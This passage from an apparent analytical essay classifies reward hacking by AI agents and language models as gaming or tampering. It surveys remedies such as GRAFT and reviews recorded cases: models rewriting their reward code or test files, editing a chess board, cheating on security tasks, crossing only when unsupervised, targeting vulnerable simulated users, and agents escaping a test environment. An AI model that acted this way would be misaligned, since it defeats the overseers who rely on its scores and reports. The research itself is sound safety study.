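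Dynalize makes the measure more accurate, so it is a remedy for gaming. But improving a measure during training adds a risk that a fixed measure doesn't have, because the agent might influence each new source of correction. Everitt and Hutter note that when a reward function learns from continuous human feedback, the user can discourage gaming as it appears, but the agent may find a way to prevent or manipulate the feedback.

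For some causal failures, the designer can undo the intervention. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes control runs in which language models fix bugs in software. Before grading, the system restores the original tests and their configuration, so the model gains nothing by editing them. This remedy is specific to reward function tampering, and a model would still get full reward for code that works only for the tested cases.

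### Training methods that treat all hacks alike

Several recent methods target reward hacking in general. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, observe that monitors miss some hacks, and that penalising the ones they catch can teach a model to hack in ways they miss. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new parameters to a language model. Training samples normally update both sets, but samples the monitor flags update only one, called the forget adapter. Developers delete the forget adapter after training, which ideally removes the model's tendency to hack. The monitor never changes the reward, so evading it doesn't increase the model's reward.

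The test of GRAFT used an arithmetic game in which a model with 8 billion parameters returns its solution and the test that the solution must pass. The model could replace the test with a trivial one, remove the check that each number appears only once, or swap in an easier problem. The first two hacks change the implemented reward function. The third is closest to input tampering, because it gives an intact test false information about the problem. The monitor detected only trivial tests. When these were penalised, the model stopped using them and removed the check in about 26 percent of its answers. With GRAFT, the model used trivial tests in up to 38 percent of answers during training, but after GRAFT's deletion step the rate of all hacks was close to zero. On a version of the game where hacking was impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

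In a smaller experiment, a model got extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor missed "indeed". This is plain gaming, since the model didn't interfere with the reward process, and GRAFT reduced it too. Developers can therefore use GRAFT without first classifying the hack. However, the method works only if what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks carries over to undetected ones, and it can fail if the model hacks so often that it never practises the real task. Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties were known to backfire, and they didn't measure how common such settings are. The monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments followed simple rules, whereas a developer might well use a language model.

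Other methods are just as general. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a coding agent's internal activity as it works, but only when that activity passes a threshold in a direction associated with hacking. Booth's TIME article *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (2026) reports on a study of a promising way to discourage models from cheating by changing how developers train them. "Cheating" covers both gaming and tampering.

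Another method limits the damage from hacking by telling models during training that hacking is allowed. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage*, Anthropic found that models trained this way were less likely to go on to deception and sabotage. The company uses the method when training Claude, in case it fails to notice some hacks. In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic game, prompts of this kind reduced the hacking the model learned but did not eliminate it.

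*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. We can't tell from the lower rate alone whether developers improved their measures, secured them, or changed what the models try to do.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

The table sets the main remedies against a flawed measure and the three types of tampering.

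| Remedy | Flawed measure (gaming) | Reward function tampering | Feedback tampering | Input tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for noise | Only random error | No | No | No |
| Limit optimisation | Often | Only if tampering is hard to find | Only if tampering is hard to find | Only if tampering is hard to find |
| Improve the measure | Yes | No | No, and may add new openings | Only tricks it recognises |
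| Judge plans by the present function, ignoring later changes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direct Bayesian learning | Only flaws that feedback reveals | Yes, if the agent's inference stays intact | Yes, with a correct likelihood | No, if the inputs are still camera images |
| Belief-based rewards | No | No | No | Yes, with accurate beliefs |
| MONA | Only over several steps | Only over several steps | Only over several steps | Only over several steps |
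| GRAFT | If detected hacks resemble the rest | If detected hacks resemble the rest | Untested | If detected hacks resemble the rest |

The strongest evidence that gaming and tampering differ comes from comparing two rows with identical outcomes. In one, the agent flipped the weight for rocks, and in the other, the agent's programmer added the rocks by mistake. Judging plans by the present function stops the first agent, because the correct weights give the full board −1, but not the second, whose present function gives that board 3. Correcting the formula stops the second agent but not the first, whose formula was correct all along.

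The experiment with the blocks supports the same conclusion. The detector's penalty was meant to improve the measure, and it helped only the agent that couldn't reach its rewards. Results for the standard agent varied by about 20 percentage points between runs, so the comparison is imperfect, but a rate of 84 percent makes a hidden benefit unlikely.

The same decision process can describe a weight tile or a bonus switch, but the label changes what the agent does. A designer who wants the agent to use its present reward function has to tell it which part of the state that function is. The agent ignores the tile when scoring a plan if it is labelled as a weight, but treats it as part of the board and steps on it if it is labelled as a bonus switch. The distinction is therefore part of the agent's design, and the designer has to draw it before the remedy can work.

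Developers can use MONA and GRAFT without first classifying a hack as gaming or tampering. For MONA, it matters whether the hack takes one step or several, and for GRAFT, whether it resembles the hacks that the monitor catches. Classification can wait until a hack gets through. A MONA agent might win undeserved approval with a single message to its overseer. If the message exploited a gap in the overseer's knowledge, giving the overseer better information would help. If it changed what the overseer wants, the developer would need approval that the message can't influence. Decoupling the question from the action would provide this only if the message raised approval of every action equally.

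## Classifying recorded cases, from gridworlds to language models

Labeling a recorded failure under both schemes requires knowing what the designers wanted, what they measured and what the agent changed. Published rates of "cheating" or "reward hacking" often omit what the agent changed, so some of the cases below have only a partial classification. The adversarial category also requires knowing whether the agent had aims of its own. None of these studies establishes that, so the Goodhart labels here describe only the mechanism.

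### The gridworlds of 2017

In the tomato-watering grid that Leike and colleagues designed, the agent waters plants by walking onto their tiles, and each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The hidden reward counts the plants that are watered, while the observed reward counts those that look watered to the agent. When the agent enters a cell containing a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, so it gets the most observed reward by staying there.

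The boat-race grid is a simplified version of CoastRunners. The agent earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 at every step. By stepping on and off a single arrow tile, it earns 3 − 2 = 1 every two steps, or 50 over a 100-step episode. Driving laps earns the same amount, but only laps raise the hidden reward.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow (an extension of DQN), for a million steps on each grid. Both learned to use the bucket and to move back and forth over one arrow tile. The published results are learning curves rather than episode counts, and they omit the worst quarter of the 20 runs because A2C was unstable. They therefore show that ordinary agents can learn to tamper, but not how reliably they do it.

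"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) classifies both the boat race and the tomato-watering environment as reward gaming. Under Everitt and Hutter's scheme, only the boat race is gaming. Using the bucket in the tomato environment, which makes every plant look watered, is input tampering, because the rule for counting watered plants stays the same but the agent's observations no longer depend on the plants. It is also a causal Goodhart failure of the intermediary kind, since the observations lie on the causal path from the plants to the reward.

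The boat race is harder to place among the Goodhart categories. Krakovna and Kumar's table lists CoastRunners as extremal, and the boat race would get the same label. But shuttling earns no more than driving laps, so the score is not extreme. The boat race could also be a causal failure, because progress leads to reward through entering arrow tiles, and the agent enters them without making progress.

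Leike and colleagues raise an objection to blaming the agent in either grid. The agent can't tell from the rewards alone whether the bucket only changes what the agent sees or is an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. Calling the bucket tampering therefore doesn't imply that the agent knew the difference.

### The same grids with language-model agents

Çağatan and Zhao ran four language models on text versions of the grids in June 2026, for 100 episodes each, without training them on the task. On the tomato grid, the averages were:

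| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The model with no gap between its rewards also watered the most plants. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps of the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observation channel, which would be input tampering. But the prompts didn't mention tomatoes, buckets or reward, and a model that wandered into the bucket by accident would also produce a gap. The size of the observed reward is also evidence against a deliberate strategy. The estimated maximum is about 55, and even if that is halved because these episodes were half as long as the original ones, GPT-5-mini collected only about half of what it could have earned by going straight to the bucket and staying there.

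In the grid with the sometimes-absent supervisor, the short route crosses a tile that carries a punishment of 30 if the supervisor is present, which happens half the time. The hidden reward subtracts the 30 for every crossing, supervised or not, so the average gap between the visible and hidden rewards shows how often a model crossed unpunished. GPT-5-mini's gap of 14.7 means it did so in 49 percent of episodes, or nearly every episode without a supervisor.

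Judging by its observed reward, GPT-5-mini ignored the supervisor rather than exploiting its absence. Reaching the goal adds 50 and each step subtracts 1, so a model that gets there in seven steps earns 43 before any punishment. If it crosses the tile every time, punishment takes away 15 on average, leaving 28. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was 28.09, so it evidently took the short route whether or not anyone was watching.

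Training seems to have changed this for a larger model. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes with a policy-gradient method. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. The gap is again 15, but a model punished in half its episodes could not earn 40, so this one seems to have learned to cross only when nobody was watching. The 7-billion-parameter model earned an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10 in two of its three runs, which fits a model that always crosses.

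Crossing only when the supervisor is absent is gaming, because the model leaves the reward process alone and exploits the fact that the punishment is sometimes missing. No Goodhart category fits it well. The punishment is missing in half of all episodes, so the situation is familiar, and the model does nothing to the measure. That leaves regressional Goodhart, but the error isn't random noise, since the model can observe in advance when it will occur.

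On the boat race, the trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled into shuttling back and forth, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no training on the grid, drove laps and earned an observed reward of 24.07 and a hidden reward of 48.42. The observed rewards of the two policies are almost the same, although only driving laps accomplishes the task.

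Çağatan and Zhao attribute the shuttling to a lack of exploration. The models found the nearest source of reward immediately and never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. On the supervisor grid, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the same kind of convergence. Untrained models failed partly because they didn't know the task. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward on the boat race from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the score of the model that drove laps without being told.

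Good behaviour can also be accidental. In a grid where the agent can disable its own off-switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward by letting itself be switched off, having mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. The training runs did not include the tomato grid, so they provide evidence that reward optimisation strengthens gaming but no evidence about tampering.

### Language models that rewrote their reward

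The best-known experiment on reward function tampering in language models is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024). It trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious exploits. In early tasks, the model could earn reward by flattering users or agreeing with their politics. In later ones, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The last environment, which was not used in training, gave the model access to the code that computed its reward.

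The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. In 7 of the 45, it also altered tests that might have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. The first model's rate would have produced about 137 cases in that many trials, so chance can't explain the difference. Training the model not to flatter users lowered the rate of tampering but did not eliminate it.

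Both labels are clear here. The model changed the implemented reward function, and it set the measure directly without affecting the goal, which is metric manipulation. The behaviors it learned earlier are harder to classify. Altering the checklist was already input tampering, because the reward then depended on a false record. The model therefore went from flattery to tampering with the inputs, and then to tampering with the function, although people often describe the result as gaming that grew into tampering.

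Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined how well such experiments support concerns about losing control of AI. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered it fully, and would generalise to real use. For reward hacking, they found two independent studies with positive results, including the spread from simple gaming to direct reward tampering. Their verdict was "weakly plausible", because the base rates are low and nobody had confirmed that the behaviour emerges under natural conditions.

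This verdict grades the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability. Uuk and colleagues published it in October 2026, but their search for studies ended in August 2025 and covered models released up to mid-2025.

### Hacks in production training

A study Anthropic published in November 2025 comes closer to natural conditions. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training process where those tricks worked. The model learned to use them. As soon as its hacks succeeded in more than about 2 percent of episodes, its scores worsened on all six of the study's tests for misaligned behaviour. This did not happen in a comparison run that discouraged hacking. In one test, the hacking model tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 percent of the time.

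The hacks are not all of the same type. Some altered how the test results were reported, which is reward function tampering. In others, the model gave an answer built to pass any comparison with the correct one. This is gaming or tampering depending on what counts as part of the grader. The model exploited a careless comparison, but the comparison ran code that the model had written, so the model can also be seen as having replaced part of the grader. Under either reading, the Goodhart failure is causal, because in every case the model produced a passing result without improving the program.

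The documents are the main reason for caution, because models that have read about an exploit don't have to discover it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to elicit hacking by reinforcement learning alone in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers varied the feedback, the mix of exploits and the training settings, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. But much smaller models found the loophole in the boat race immediately, probably because a boat can reach it in one move, whereas an exploit in a coding environment may take several correct steps before it earns any reward.

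Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for reward hacking to spread to new tasks. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models directly on examples of minor hacks increased their hacking on more serious tasks. The paper doesn't separate gaming from tampering.

The self-grading experiment described earlier is a simpler case, since the model had no code to exploit. It is reward function tampering, because the model's grade for its own summary is the output of the implemented reward function, and the designers intended the model to grade honestly. Its Goodhart label is metric manipulation. It is unclear how much of the grade inflation came from training.

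### Models trained on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) reports the clearest experiments on feedback. Language models were trained to earn good ratings from simulated users seeking, for example, emotional support or help with a booking, and they learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 percent of the users were open to manipulation, a model learned to recognise and target those users while treating everyone else appropriately.

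A model that says a booking has gone through when it hasn't may get a good rating from a user who can't check. This is gaming, as is a credible summary that misses key points. If a model encourages a harmful habit and the user comes to want that encouragement, the model has changed the source of the feedback, which is feedback tampering. If the user wanted encouragement from the start and the model merely detected this, it is gaming, though the transcript might look the same.

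The targeting resembles the agent that visits the fool instead of the expert, except that the model can't choose who rates it and can only adapt to the person it has. Under the Goodhart scheme, the failure is causal whichever type applies, because the model produces approval by means other than helping. The users were all simulated, so the 2 percent figure shows that a model can learn to target vulnerable users even when they are rare, but it doesn't measure how many real people are vulnerable.

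Such a failure would not show up in averages. If the model harmed the 20 vulnerable users among 1,000 and helped the rest, an audit of 30 randomly chosen conversations would miss every harmful one about 54 percent of the time.

### A verifier that checks only part of the answer

Models sometimes game a reward process that is working exactly as designed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program called the verifier accepts or rejects each answer. In one example, a model has to infer a general rule from labelled cases, but the verifier checks only whether the answer labels those cases correctly. Models often list the labels instead of inferring the rule, and the verifier accepts the list.

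Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 and q from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward goes up but the share of correct answers falls from 0.40 to 0.36. In general, correctness falls whenever

p · (growth of q) > (1 − q) · (growth of p).

The left side is the model's loss as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is its gain as more answers pass. Growth in q is partly self-reinforcing, because wrong answers contribute to training in proportion to their share of the accepted ones. Other things being equal, a larger share trains the model more strongly to produce wrong answers.

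Moya and colleagues proved that nobody can detect this from the training record alone. The record contains the questions, the answers and the verifier's decisions, and it would have the same distribution if every accepted answer were correct. Even someone who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't tell which ones from the record. The proof resembles the earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, where a mirror-image environment produces the same observations. But if auditors check whether some of the accepted answers are correct, a correction based on their findings can make wrong answers less likely and correct ones more likely. In an experiment with a language model, this correction reversed a decline in correctness.

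This case is gaming without tampering. A saved copy of the verifier would accept the same answers, so securing the verifier would not stop the gaming. The Goodhart category depends on whether one looks at a single answer or at training. A single answer that lists the labels is an intermediary intervention, like a teacher filling in a pupil's answer sheet. But Moya and colleagues model training as a shift of probability among a fixed set of answers, which is selection. The category is then extremal if such lists were rare when the designers tested the verifier, and regressional if they were already common.

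### Measuring OpenAI's o3

A deployed model usually receives no reward. Researchers who test it compute a score, which takes the place of the observed reward in both schemes.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found hacking by OpenAI's model o3 in two sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, METR inspected runs with unusually high scores. It then read every run in the three task families where it had found hacking, and found many more cases, because many attempts had failed to produce a high score. On HCAST, where all scores are capped at 1, it used another model to flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms.

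METR's final counts of reward hacking by o3 were 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench (30 percent) and 8 of 1,087 on HCAST (0.7 percent). METR thought the difference arose because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. The rates therefore depend on the tests as well as the model.

Some of o3's methods are easy to classify individually. On tasks that rewarded fast programs, it sometimes returned an answer that the scoring program had already computed. This is gaming, since the scorer remained intact, and the Goodhart failure is again an intermediary intervention. It also sometimes interfered with how the program's running time was measured. The scoring formula was unchanged, but the recorded time no longer depended on the actual running time, so this is input tampering and a causal failure.

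### Hard-coded answers and edited tests

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark in which the difference between gaming and tampering is unusually easy to see. An agent gets a programming problem and the files containing its tests. It can cheat by writing the expected outputs into its program, or by editing the test files.

An agent that hard-codes the expected outputs games the tests, because its program passes the original tests. An agent that edits the test files tampers with the implemented reward function, and its program would fail the original tests. Both programs pass without solving the problem, so both cases are causal in the Goodhart scheme. When the agent hard-codes the outputs, the test results are an intermediary, whereas editing the tests changes another cause of the score.

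Gabor and colleagues used three detectors. One looks for edits to the test files and can find only tampering. Another runs the program on tests that the agent hasn't seen, which can expose both tampering and gaming but may also flag an honest program with a bug. The third, a language model that judges the agent's work, was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the unseen tests added little. Comparing the first detector with the other two would give separate rates for tampering and gaming, which most benchmarks don't report.

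### Changing the board in a chess game

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, researchers told language models to win against a chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game without any encouragement, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after hearing that normal play wouldn't work. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* repeated the test with different instructions:

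| Instruction | o3 hacked | o3 only planned or hinted | o1-preview hacked | o1-preview only planned or hinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 72% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| Do not cheat | 12% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Do not modify the board | 25% | 40% | 4% | 13% |
| Do not manipulate the environment | 16% | 39% | 2% | 2% |

Whether changing the stored position counts as tampering depends on the task, just as a tile could be either a weight in the reward program or a bonus switch. If the designers wanted to see good chess, the stored position is evidence of how well the model played, and falsifying it is input tampering. If they wanted the engine to lose by any available means, the model did as they asked and there was no failure of either kind. Someone testing how the engine behaves in a lost position might edit the same file as an ordinary part of the test.

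The additional instructions remove some of this doubt because they state an intended condition in advance. The 72 percent under the standard prompt may include cases where the model treated editing as allowed. That explanation is much harder to apply to the 12 percent recorded after the instruction not to cheat, so the two figures shouldn't be treated as measuring the same failure.

### Cheating on security tasks

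The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably report having done so. Constantin (2026) writes in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

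In a separate study, *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks with three prompts. Each task hides a flag, a secret piece of text that a model is meant to obtain by breaking into a system. With the standard prompt, models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so the honest pass rate was 26.1 percent. Models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions and reading files from the system that ran the test.

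Most of this behaviour is gaming. The model submits a genuine flag, and the checker correctly recognises it, but the model has not done the work that the flag is supposed to prove. The flag lies between the work and the score, so the failure is an intermediary intervention. Inspecting only the checker for damage would not reveal it.

Kouremetis also tested whether instructions could prevent cheating. With the strictest prompt, the rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when given an instruction not to. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Reading that infrastructure isn't tampering, but it brings a model closer to the parts it would need to change in order to tamper.

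Earlier audits had found much lower rates, including 0.3 percent from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The tasks, models and definitions differ, so the hundredfold range doesn't measure progress or decline.

### Newer models and lower rates

The report that Cawley covered on 6 December 2026 comes from the security company Gray Swan. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the same benchmark.

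| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat less on this benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. But the estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its exact rank among the models that cheat least is uncertain, though its gap from Grok 4.7 is far too large to be sampling error.

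Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file another team was still using. It did free the space, so this is gaming, or perhaps just carelessness. Because tampering is only one part of the total cheating rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of tampering with the scorer in these scenarios was at most 0.8 percent, and Grok 4.7's was somewhere between 0 and 50.9 percent.

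AISI's finding that every model attempted to cheat is compatible with these figures, because a model that cheats in one run out of a hundred counts as having cheated. With enough runs, almost any model will cheat at least once. The finding shows that developers haven't eliminated the behaviour, though it has become rare for some models in one set of tasks, according to Gray Swan's figures.

Cheating rates can also change when agents see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When agents heard that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On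 a new problem with no submissions to copy, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid defines a cheat by its purpose, passing an automated check, so the rates include both gaming and tampering.

A real incident in July 2026 had a similar mixture. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents also broke out of the test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Stealing the test answers would be gaming, because the scorer would still work correctly, but deceiving the scorer could be gaming or tampering, depending on the method.

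User reports distinguish some of the types, but they can't provide rates. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, 87 as falsified metrics and 45 as tampering with tests, and one complaint can have several labels. The incidents are unverified, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each complaint.

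Researchers could get better data by labelling hacks before a test begins. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants detectable hacks in command-line tasks for agents, so that a program can identify each hack without human inspection or a language model's judgement. The designer of a planted hack already knows whether it changes the grader, falsifies the grader's inputs or merely exploits a gap. Publishing those categories with the results would give separate rates of tampering and gaming.

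### How often the labels were clear

The table classifies the individual behaviours described above. It omits the pooled rates from Gray Swan, Vaid and the user complaints because those rates don't show what the agents changed.

| Behaviour | Tampering type or gaming | Goodhart category |
|---|---|---|
| Standing under the bucket | Input tampering | Causal |
| Shuttling on one arrow tile | Gaming | Extremal or causal |
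| Taking the short route only when unsupervised | Gaming | No good fit |
| Rewriting the reward code | Reward function tampering | Causal |
| Inflating self-awarded grades | Reward function tampering | Causal |
| Hacks in Anthropic's coding environments | Some reward function tampering, some disputed | Causal |
| Winning approval from vulnerable users | Gaming or feedback tampering | Causal |
| Listing labels instead of the rule | Gaming | Causal, extremal or regressional |
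| Interfering with the measurement of time | Input tampering | Causal |
| Returning the scorer's own answer | Gaming | Causal |
| Editing the test files | Reward function tampering | Causal |
| Writing the expected outputs into a program | Gaming | Causal |
| Finding a flag without breaking in | Gaming | Causal |
| Changing the stored chess position | Input tampering or no failure | Causal or no failure |

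The tampering scheme gave a clear label in 11 of the 14 cases, and the Goodhart scheme did in 10. The cases are well-known or well-described examples, not a random sample, so these proportions are weak evidence about failures in general.

All ten cases with a clear Goodhart label are causal. Five are tampering, three are gaming and two are of uncertain type, so an engineer who knows only that a failure is causal can't tell whether to secure the tests or write better ones. Where the Goodhart category was unclear, it was usually because training had selected a behaviour that was also an intervention by the agent. Training selected for the bucket too, but the bucket causes reward independently of watering plants, so the causal description fits better.

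The causal classification of tampering was hard to apply at the boundaries of the reward process. This happened when the grader ran the model's own code, when the person giving feedback might have changed, and when one file held both the game and the evidence of who had won. To settle these cases, even after more runs, the designers would have to say what they had meant to keep out of the agent's reach.
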